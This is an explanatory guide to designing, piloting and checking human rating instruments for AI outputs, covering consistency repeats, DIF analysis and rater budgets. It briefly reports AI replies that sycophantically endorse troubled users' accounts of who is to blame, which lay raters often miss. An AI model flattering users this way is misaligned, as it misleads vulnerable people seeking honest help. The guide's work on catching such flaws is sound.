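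Non-expert raters can apply a criterion only if they can recognise when it is met. Chi and colleagues wrote their definitions with a clinical psychologist and adapted them for lay raters, who still missed 40% of the endorsement. "Agrees with the user's account of who is to blame" may be a better criterion than "reinforces the user's appraisal", but raters still have to notice subtle agreement in a kind reply.

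More precise wording won't remove all disagreement. Physicians in HealthBench disagreed more often on criteria that called for value judgments, but the wording and the length of the answer together explained only about 1% of the differences. A list of criteria also can't cover mistakes its author didn't foresee, so the expert should still read a random sample of answers in full, including some that passed every criterion.

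### Help from AI, and the risk of anchoring

An AI model can help a rater by criticising an answer, writing tests for a program or breaking a task into smaller steps. Another method is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person judges. Wen and colleagues mention all four methods but note that researchers had mostly not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

An AI model could probably point out some of the endorsement that lay raters miss, though Chi and colleagues didn't test this. In their study, the two AI judges agreed with the trained raters' average on endorsement at 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.41 for the lay raters' average. AI help looks less promising for judging research proposals, where the best model that Baig and colleagues tested matched the researchers' preferences only 60% of the time.

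The main risk is anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see. Tallam describes a controlled study in which crowd workers did subjective labelling tasks with or without an AI's suggested labels. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but made them more confident and moved their choices closer to the AI's. When the researchers tested the model against these labels, its score rose because the labels partly reflected its own suggestions.

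Anchoring can still improve accuracy if the AI is better than the raters. Suppose five raters working alone are each right 60% of the time, and an AI critic is right 80% of the time. If everyone copies the critic, the majority is right 80% of the time instead of 68%. But the developer has paid five people to repeat one AI judgment. If the critic comes from the same family as the model under test, the raters may also approve mistakes that both models make.

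A safer procedure is to have raters record their own verdict before they see the critique, then let them revise it. The developer should keep both verdicts and, on answers an expert has already checked, count how many verdicts changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. For example, if raters judge 60 of 100 answers correctly on their own and 72 after reading the critique, they may have corrected 20 mistakes and made 8 new ones. The new mistakes are cases where the critic misled raters, and on similar answers the developer should use an expert or show no critique.

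## Testing the instrument before and during use

A bad question is harder to notice than a misleading AI critic, which a designer can detect by comparing raters' verdicts with an expert's. Raters usually answer a bad question anyway, and their answers look like any other data. The designer therefore has to test the instrument on a few people before launch and keep testing it afterwards.

### The steps in order

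| Step | What the designer learns | What should stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Raters think aloud | How people read each item and what they check | Raters give the same answer for different reasons |
| Small pilot | Agreement, time per task, options nobody uses | Raters miss known errors, or many can't answer |
| Revision and second pilot | Whether the change worked | The old problem remains on new outputs |
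| Two versions, assigned at random | Whether wording or layout changes the results | The versions favour different models, and nothing shows which is right |
| Repeated items | Whether raters agree with themselves | Raters are hardly more consistent than guessing |
| Launch with a small first batch | Whether the pilot results hold for all raters | Accuracy on check items falls well below the pilot's |
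| Monitoring | Whether standards drift | Scores change for outputs that haven't changed |

The designer should set exact limits for acceptable results before seeing the results, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. No published limits suit every project. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets and found that they rarely mentioned pilots or rater training. They also note that few researchers have measured how much such steps improve the data.

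### Listening to raters think

In a think-aloud interview, a rater reads the task aloud and says everything that comes to mind while answering. If she says "it sounds sure of itself, so I'd call it accurate", the designer learns that the accuracy item is measuring tone, which her score alone wouldn't have shown.

*Think-aloud interviews* (2019) describes hour-long sessions with students: ten minutes of instructions, about thirty of questions and twenty of review. The interviewer doesn't interrupt during the questions and asks for clarification only at the end. In the review, a designer can ask "What were you thinking when you answered the question?", a standard probe from the US government's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 2 Addendum*.

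The government guidelines recommend choosing interviewees for their relevant experience, not at random. For the tax assistant, this means including both first-time filers and people who know tax well. The guidelines also recommend pausing to revise a question as soon as a problem appears, and continuing the interviews until they reveal little new.

Finding the problems in a set of questions may take more cognitive interviews than designers expect. In *The Effect of Sample Size on Cognitive Interview Findings*, Blair, Conrad and colleagues (2006) deliberately damaged 60 survey questions and ran 90 interviews, which revealed 210 different problems. They then drew smaller samples from the 90 interviews to see how many problems each sample revealed.

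| Interviews | Problems found on average | Share of the 210 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46 | 22% |
| 15 | 93 | 44% |
| 50 | 169 | 80% |

Small samples found a larger share of the serious problems than of the minor ones, but still missed some serious ones. These percentages don't apply directly to an instrument with four items, which has far fewer problems than 60 damaged questions, but the same arithmetic applies. If one rater in ten misreads an item, five interviews have a 41% chance of including at least one such rater, and fifteen have a 79% chance. Three rounds of five interviews, with revisions in between, would be a reasonable plan.

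Thinking aloud also changes the task a little. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who thought aloud solved 49% of problems, while those who worked silently solved 53%. Thinking aloud also took longer, so these sessions are a poor basis for setting time limits.

### The pilot and the revision

In the pilot, perhaps ten raters judge about 30 outputs using the real interface and time limit. Some of the outputs should contain errors that the designer has already confirmed. The designer can then see how many of these errors raters catch, how long they take, and whether those who choose "I can't judge this" do so because the item is unclear or because they lack knowledge.

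Klie and colleagues recommend treating the pilot as the first of many cycles. After raters finish each batch, the designer evaluates it and corrects the guidelines, the training or the ratings before the next batch, so that the rules change only between batches.

Some projects set a pass mark for agreement between raters. For a dataset about states of mind, *Modeling Multi-Dimensional Cognitive States in Large Language Models under Cognitive Crowding* (2026) reports that raters trained on 50 examples with known labels, and that the researchers revised the guidelines until Cohen's kappa exceeded 0.75. A pass mark prevents a hurried launch, but raters who keep practising on the same examples may reach it by remembering the answers, so the deciding test should use new outputs. Kappa also depends on how common each answer is, so a mark that suits one item may be impossible to reach on another.

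### Comparing two versions

Once the instrument seems to work, the designer can compare two versions of it by randomly assigning raters to one or the other and giving both groups the same outputs. If different raters instead used one version last month and the other this month, a difference in ratings could come from the raters rather than the versions.

Suppose 40 raters check ten tax answers with planted errors. Half see "How accurate is this answer?" and half see "Is every date and amount in this answer correct?" The first group catches 52% of the errors on average and the second 68%. If raters' individual rates typically vary by 20 percentage points, the standard error of the difference is:

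0.20 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.063

The second wording is better by 16 points, with a 95% range of about 3 to 29. This is decent evidence that the second wording is better, but the range is too wide to give a good estimate of how much better.

The same design can compare larger changes. *CIG* (2026) describes a study of how much new information each remark adds to a discussion, in which raters give a single overall score in one version and separate scores for novelty, relevance and implications in another. Higher agreement doesn't necessarily make a version better, since raters might agree more on an overall score because they all judge by length.

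A designer can also test two wordings that are supposed to mean the same thing. Any clear difference between their ratings is a warning. Such pairs are hard to write, though. Ghafouri and colleagues, whose paper questions whether human ratings reflect real preferences, give "harmfulness" and "How dangerous is this prompt?" as an acceptable pair. But an insult can be harmful without being dangerous, so different ratings for the two might be sensible.

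### Asking the same rater twice

Repeated items show whether raters agree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that raters don't remember their first answers. They estimate that each rater needs 15 to 20 repeats. A rater would have to judge at least 300 items to reach 15 repeats at 5%, so shorter projects need a higher share.

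On a 100-point scale, they count two answers as consistent if they are within 15 points. A rater's consistency is then:

consistency = repeats within 15 points / all repeats

Even 20 repeated items give only a rough estimate of a rater's consistency. If a rater gives the same answer on 16 of them, or 80%, the margin of error is about 18 points either way. On yes-or-no items, someone who answers at random will repeat her earlier answer about half the time, so 20 repeats are enough to spot a rater who answers almost at random, but not to rank good raters.

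Repeats are one of four consistency tests that Ghafouri and colleagues propose.

| Test | What the same rater judges | What inconsistency suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Over time | The same item on two occasions | No real view |
| Framing | The same content in different words | A view that depends on the wording |
| Order | The same two outputs in the opposite order | Satisficing or a position habit |
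| Across items | Different items about the same value | No coherent view, or an unsettled one |

These tests are meant to separate four types of answer. A *non-attitude* comes from someone who has no opinion but has to click something. A *constructed preference* is an opinion the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. A *measurement artifact* comes from a fault in the process, such as the rater misunderstanding the task. A *genuine preference* reflects what the rater values, even if she hasn't fully made up her mind.

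The researchers would drop non-attitudes, redesign questions that produce constructed preferences, fix whatever causes artifacts, and keep genuine preferences, including those that conflict.

### A greeting scored 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these types in PRISM, a public dataset of scores for chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which a rater gave the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. When the prompt was "Hello", one rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.

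The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, including the greeting, because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain such scores. They classified 14 as constructed preferences. For example, a rater gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases were artifacts, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that just repeated the prompt. The last case was a genuine but unsettled view about a political statement.

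These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent cases and don't report how many repeated ratings were consistent. They also assigned the types themselves, partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk counted as non-attitudes almost by definition. They matched repeated ratings on prompt, reply and model, but don't report matching the earlier conversation, which could have affected how suitable a greeting seemed.

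The broader figures depend on what counts as similar. The researchers used a program that measures how close two texts are in meaning, and found 683 pairs of replies in PRISM with a similarity of at least 0.9. In 136 of these pairs (19.9%), the scores were at least 15 points apart. But only 65 of those 136 had identical replies, and in the rest the rater may have had good reason to score one reply higher. An appendix gives a rate of 54.9% at the same threshold, from a much larger set of pairs, but the researchers do not reconcile the two figures.

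### Harm scores for equivalent prompts

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Nobody scored the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts, lowering the similarity threshold to 0.7. They found seven pairs, but four differed in ways that should affect the score. The other three made the same request in different words.

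Across those three pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 comparisons and were within 15 points in 70.8%. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another request for much the same thing.

| Equivalent pair | Average for each wording | Differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
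| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the app, individual raters changed their scores a lot, but in both directions, so the average barely moved. For the reactor, one wording seemed more harmful on average, and adding raters wouldn't remove that difference. Without exact repeats, nobody can tell how much of the individual variation came from the wording and how much would have appeared anyway.

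Removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here, because the researchers sorted prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much a rater's scores varied within each theme compared with random groups of prompts. A rater who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones on the same theme could therefore look inconsistent.

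In the simulation behind this result, five raters at a time voted on each prompt. The researchers removed the less consistent half of the raters, who had given harm scores about 13 points lower on average. An appendix reports that the result of the vote changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted and on 11 when only the less consistent half did, but doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6% figure. A fair comparison would also remove half the raters at random, because any change of panel flips some close votes.

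It isn't clear what a developer should do with such raters either. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't compare reward models trained with and without these raters' data, and they say the effect is an open question. For now, their results are a good reason to include repeats, but not to discard half the raters.

### Objections to the consistency tests

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a better statistical model could absorb the noise, for example by giving each rater her own level of reliability. They reply that the four types need different treatment, so a single noise setting isn't enough. They're right that someone has to fix a badly worded question, whatever model is used. But repeats would improve the statistical model too, so both sides have reason to collect them.

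Another objection is that errors average out in large datasets. This seems true of the app prompts above but not of the reactor prompts. A third objection is cost. In the researchers' example, a project collects 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, so 5% repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 budget, which is cheap for what they can reveal.

The strongest rival explanation for the inconsistency is that raters weren't paying attention. The researchers answer that it persisted among people who passed attention checks and depended on the content. They also found that traits such as age, education and political views hardly predicted it. But someone who passes a check can still skim the next reply, and people probably skim greetings more than most things. Inattention may explain more of the 44 cases than the researchers allow.

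They concede that human ratings may become less important as developers rely on other rewards, and that nobody knows how common these problems are in the data companies actually use.

### Raters who consistently read an item differently

Consistency tests can't detect that raters understand a word differently if each rater always uses the same meaning. For example, an accountant may always take "clear" to mean precise, while a first-time tax filer always takes it to mean free of jargon.

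Differential item functioning analysis, or DIF, can find this by comparing the groups on one item after allowing for their general differences. Suppose both groups score the same tax answers on three items:

| Item | First-time filers | Accountants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every date and amount is correct | 3.8 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| The user could take the next step | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| The explanation is clear | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

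The accountants are a little harsher on everything, which explains 0.3 of the gap on clarity. The remaining 0.8 is specific to clarity, so the two groups probably understand or apply that item differently.

A full analysis uses a statistical model instead of averages. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, give a version for raters, called a many-facet Rasch model. Put in words, it is:

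log(chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = output − item − rater − step

*Output* is how much of the quality the text has, *item* is how hard it is to get a high score on that question, *rater* is the person's severity, and *step* is how hard it is to move up from one score to the next. When the right side equals 1, the rater has a 73% chance of giving the higher of the two scores, as with a reward gap of 1 in the Bradley-Terry equation. For a rater whose severity is higher by 1, the chance is 50%. To look for DIF, the analyst adds a term for each combination of group and item. A term far from zero indicates that the item works differently for that group.

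Sachdeva and colleagues applied such models to 50,000 online comments that 10,000 people had rated on ten items related to hate speech. They studied a related effect, in which a group of raters responds differently to certain content. After allowing for how hateful each comment was, they found that people were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments about their own racial group. The researchers call this sensitivity rather than bias because there is no correct answer to compare the ratings with, and the people targeted may notice something that others miss.

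The same methods work for AI raters. *Rating the Raters* (2026) reports that language models applied the overall "hate speech" label more readily than their general severity as raters would predict, but seemed to interpret the items about severe content more literally than people did. *Identifying Annotator Bias*, by Amidei, Piwek and Willis, proposes using a similar approach alongside ordinary agreement scores to find unusual raters and improve guidelines.

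Ignoring DIF can hide real differences between groups. In a questionnaire about AI agents in online dating, *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) found two items that worked differently in two language versions. The language groups looked almost the same when the analysis treated every item as equivalent. When it allowed those two items to differ, the English-language group was more willing to accept contact from someone else's agent, a difference that simply adding up the scores would have missed.

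A designer should also check whether groups use the scale differently. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) compared raters by their average rating and by how often they chose 1 or 5. Someone who picks extreme scores on every item is showing a general habit rather than a different understanding of one question.

Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis doesn't show why an item works differently across groups, and it finds differences only between groups the designer chose to compare. It could miss, for example, that accountants disagree among themselves about what "clear" means. If every item is affected equally, the model will also attribute the difference to rater severity. A few think-aloud interviews with people from each group are the best way to interpret the result.

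### How many raters each output needs

After the pilot, the designer can estimate how many raters to average. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters when one rater's reliability is r:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one rater's reliability is 0.4, three raters have a combined reliability of 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67. Five reach 0.77 and ten reach 0.87, so going from five to ten doubles the cost but adds only 0.10. If one rater's reliability is just 0.08, as it was when lay raters looked for endorsement in the AI's replies to troubled Reddit users, even ten raters reach only 0.47. It would be better to improve the item or find other raters.

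The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent. If all raters trust a confident tone, the calculated reliability will be high even though the average rating is wrong.

### Dividing a budget between outputs and raters

The Spearman-Brown formula concerns the score of a single output. A developer comparing two models to see which is better also has to divide the budget between more raters for each output and more outputs.

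Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Forest vs Tree*. They fitted a simulator to five sets of human ratings on subjects such as toxicity and chatbot safety, then used it to generate answers from two models, one that matched the human ratings and one with added noise. They looked for the smallest budget with which they could reliably detect the difference, and the best way to divide that budget.

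The best division depended on the metric used to compare the models. For accuracy against the majority vote, one or two raters per item usually worked best. For total variation, which compares the whole spread of answers, having many raters per item was better. This makes sense, because a single rater can't show that people split 60–40.

For every dataset, a budget of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. An earlier study, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found that as many as 100 could be worthwhile.

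A strong result in the simulation can rest on very few conversations. For one dataset of chatbot conversations, 500 ratings were enough to detect the difference by total variation, and the result was strongest with 80 raters per conversation, which covers only about six conversations. Six tax questions might not include any about deadlines, however many people rate them. With the same 500 ratings, the confidence interval was narrowest at seven raters per conversation, which would cover about 71 conversations.

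Pandita and colleagues also didn't test their recommendations on newly collected ratings, because it would have cost too much. The simulator treated each rating as if it came from a new person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that when a simulation includes each rater's habits across items, the best number of raters rises from 40 to 100 for one dataset and from 9 to 20 for another.

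For the tax assistant, the designer could ask one or two careful raters to check the facts in many answers, and ask ten or more people to rate the tone of a smaller but varied sample. None of these studies tested how best to divide ratings between more answers and more raters per answer when training a reward model.

### Which disagreements to repair

More raters make disagreement more visible, and the designer then has to decide how to handle it. Repeating items for the same rater helps the designer find the cause. If raters disagree with each other but each is consistent, they probably have different standards, understandings or values. If their own answers also change, the item may be vague, or they may not care about the answer.

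Tallam's piece in the Hindustan Times describes a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are right, and another fails it because a citizen would miss the deadline. A majority vote would produce a score but would not resolve what the item should measure.

| Cause of the disagreement | What to do |
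|---|---|
| A rater missed a date | Correct the rating |
| The instructions don't mention omissions | Change them and recheck earlier batches |
| Groups understand a word differently | Rewrite the item and test it again |
| The user's question lacks a key fact | Judge whether the assistant asked for it |
| Raters weigh two company goals differently | Ask whoever is responsible for the policy |
| Raters have different tastes or values | Keep every answer and report the split |

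The policy row follows Tallam's example of a customer service bot that could either offer a refund or suggest more troubleshooting. She argues that the institution, not a majority of contractors, should decide which response is right.

Some common procedures remove disagreement before anyone can find its cause. *CIG* added a third rater when the first two agreed poorly, then removed the outlier. Like Nvidia's filtering, this can discard a rater who noticed something the others missed, so the designer should read a sample of the outlier's ratings before removing that rater.

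### Checking ratings against facts and outcomes

None of these tests shows that the ratings are right. If the ratings concern matters of fact, the designer can have an expert check a random sample of outputs. For example, the expert might check 200 tax answers and find errors in 40, when raters had flagged 24 of those 40 and 8 of the 160 correct answers.

The raters therefore caught 60% of the wrong answers and raised false alarms on 5% of the right ones. They flagged 16% of answers in total, although 20% were wrong. The sample must include answers that raters approved, because an expert who checks only the flagged answers won't see the 16 errors the raters missed. The designer should also calculate the catch rate separately for confident and cautious answers, since tone has misled raters before.

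An outcome item has to be checked against what happens to users later. With their permission, the developer could ask users a month afterwards whether they filed their claims successfully. Suppose 80 of 100 users succeeded after getting answers that raters thought would let them finish, compared with 74 of 100 who got answers that raters thought would leave them stuck. The 6-point gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so there is little evidence that the item predicts whether users succeed.

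That wouldn't prove the item is useless. Users who got a bad answer may have phoned the tax office, and those who failed may be less likely to reply. The developer can reduce these problems by asking whether users got other help and following up with everyone who doesn't respond. If the item still fails to predict success in a larger sample, the developer shouldn't use its scores to decide which model to release.

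### Launching and monitoring

The first batch after launch should be small enough to throw away. Pilot raters often get more attention and clearer explanations than the hundreds who follow, so later raters may not match their results. If the new raters catch far fewer known errors than the pilot raters did, the designer should find out why before buying more ratings.

Once rating is under way, the most useful tool is a fixed set of outputs that raters rescore every month, mixed in with new ones. If the average for the same 50 outputs falls from 3.6 to 3.3, a change in the assistant can't be the cause. Raters may have become stricter, or a new vendor may have trained them differently. Some of these outputs should go to raters who haven't seen them before, because people remember unusual ones.

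The designer should also keep the repeated items and the checks for fatigue, and watch how often raters choose "I can't judge this". The DIF analysis should be repeated for a new group of raters or a translation. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) gives example limits for a related test, which checks whether a questionnaire works the same way across groups. When the groups are forced to share the same settings, one standard measure of fit may worsen by no more than 0.01 and another by no more than 0.015. These limits are for questionnaires that measure people, so the designer should check that they make sense for outputs before using them.

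Any change to the instrument makes old and new scores hard to compare. Before switching, the designer can randomly assign raters to use either the old or the new version on the same outputs. If scores from the new version average 0.4 lower, a 0.4 drop after the switch doesn't mean that the assistant got worse.

### What to document

Tallam cites a review of 284 papers that evaluated long machine-written texts. More than half didn't report whether the human raters agreed, and fewer than a third explained how the researchers resolved disagreements.

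A developer should keep a record of:

- the exact wording, options, layout and order of the items, with a date for every change
- the construct each item should measure, and any rule for when two constructs conflict
- who the raters were, how the developer chose and trained them, what they earned and how much time they had
- whether they saw an AI's suggestions before answering
- the results of the interviews, pilots and version tests, including the wordings that failed
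- the number of raters per output, their agreement on each item, and their consistency on repeats
- the results of any DIF analysis and of checks against facts or later outcomes
- how the developer combined the answers, and which raters or ratings it removed and why

The dataset should keep every individual answer, with a code for the rater, the time and the version of the instrument. Ghafouri and colleagues chose their two datasets partly because most others don't record repeated ratings by the same person. If only averages or majority votes are kept, nobody can check later whether each rater gave consistent answers to repeated questions.
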